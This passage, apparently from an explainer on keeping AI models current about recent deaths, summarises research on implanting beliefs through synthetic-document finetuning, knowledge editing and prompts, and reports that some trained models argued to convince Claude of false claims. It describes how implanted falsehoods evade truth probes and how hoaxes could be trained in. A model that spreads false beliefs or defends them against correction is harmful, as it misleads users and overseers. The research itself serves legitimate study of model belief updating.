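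In the tests of related reasoning, models are never asked for the fact itself. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models given the claim in the prompt or trained on synthetic documents containing it mostly used it in such tasks. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly didn't, and they often picked up one part of the claim without connecting it to the rest.

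The methods differed more when the models were challenged. The researchers told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from "common sense and first principles". They also had Claude argue against the claim for four turns. Models often abandoned claims introduced through prompts or AlphaEdit. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept all but the most absurd claims, and some tried to convince Claude that it was wrong. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

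Abandoning the claims was right, since they were all false. But after a real death, the same weakness would let a user persuade a model to abandon a correct notice in its system prompt.

The internal evidence supported the same conclusion but was less clear. A standard probe for telling true statements from false ones classified most of the false claims from prompts and synthetic documents as true. A stricter probe could still separate most of them from true claims, but it failed on the most plausible claims from synthetic documents, including all those about events after the model's cutoff.

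The claims about earlier events are a better comparison for a recent death than those about later events, though the later events seem to be the closest match. Slocum and colleagues started the later claims from surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, and the false version was often that the event hadn't happened. A model trained without the news would already predict that. A report of a death instead contradicts the model's prediction that the person is alive. The claims about earlier events also contradicted the training text, without being absurd, and they mostly held up too.

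### Repetition and side effects

Models usually needed 2,000 to 10,000 synthetic documents to adopt a claim. Paraphrases of a single text were enough for direct questions, but varied documents worked much better for indirect ones. Training on 40,000 versions of the prime minister's obituary might teach a model that she is dead but not that her husband is a widower. Articles about the new government, her estate and her husband's later life would help it learn such consequences.

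Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and found that the choice of source made no clear difference. This is a serious weakness for news, because the training doesn't account for how reliable a source is or whether all 40,000 documents go back to one report. It would presumably implant a hoax about as firmly as a true report, so the developer has to check the report before training on it.

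The method can also make a model bring up the new fact too often. One model trained on a claim about the drug Relyvrio mentioned it when asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced this, and so did putting a short marker before each synthetic document, which teaches the model to connect the constant mentions with the marker. With both measures, the models still mentioned the subject somewhat more than before training. A chatbot with the same problem might mention the prime minister's death in answers about other politicians.

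### Facts in the prompt are less stable

A developer can put a fact in the prompt instead of training on each death, but the model may hold it less firmly than a fact trained into its weights. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained models to treat any fact in a marked part of the system prompt as their own knowledge. This worked less well for facts dated after the training cutoff, which the models tended to attribute to the prompt. Under push-back, models also stuck to facts in the prompt less often than to facts the researchers had separately trained into a model, and facts from after the cutoff were among those they stuck to least.

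A recent death is such a fact. The attribution is useful because "according to the information I was given, she died on Monday" shows the user where the claim comes from. The lower stability is another reason to keep a record of the death in the input at every turn and to search again when a user objects.

### Retraining, small updates and retrieval

A developer can therefore wait for the next full model, make a small update to the current one, or leave the weights alone and rely on search. The table compares these options for one death.

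| | Full retraining | Knowledge editing | Synthetic documents | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Until the next model, often months | Short, plus testing | Time to write, train and test | Minutes after the first report, if the product searches |
| Cost | Very high, but shared by all new facts | Low for each fact | $16 to $80 for the documents, plus training | Small, but repeated with every search |
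| Side effects | Other behaviour may change as well | Errors in related facts | Too many mentions of the death | None in the weights, but hoaxes can enter the input |
| Correcting a false report | Wait for another model | Edit again and retest | Remove the update or train again | Use the retraction in the next answer |

At Slocum and colleagues' figures for two cheap models, the documents for 1,000 deaths would cost the developer $16,000 to $80,000 and total about 20 billion tokens (the word pieces that models process). Plausible facts can need fewer documents if the model reads each one several times. At the same prices, 2,000 documents would cost about $1 to $4. But the researchers put at most 40 claims into one model, a smaller Llama, so it is unclear how well 1,000 deaths would hold up together.

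A false report is much easier to remove from a search system than from a model's weights. If an outlet retracts its story, a search can find the retraction, and the product can delete its own record. A model that has learned the false death from synthetic documents may generate arguments against the retraction when a user shows it. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned models by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged, so a developer could remove the add-on to restore the original model. This is simple if the add-on contains only the false death, but if it contains 1,000 deaths, the developer has to train it again without the false one.

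Full retraining is the most natural way to update everything connected with a death, because the new text includes obituaries, articles about the successor and years of writing in the past tense. But retraining doesn't guarantee that the model will use what it has learned. Most of the models that had learned about Vietnam's new provinces still gave the old ones when a question didn't mention a date. The new model will also have little or no information about deaths around or after its own cutoff.

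Retrieval is the best choice for the first days and weeks, when reports are most likely to be wrong. A small update to the weights makes sense mainly for products that can't search, such as offline models, and for the few deaths that affect many answers, such as a head of government's. Even then, the developer should wait until several independent sources have confirmed the death, because a false report is as hard to remove from the weights as a true one.
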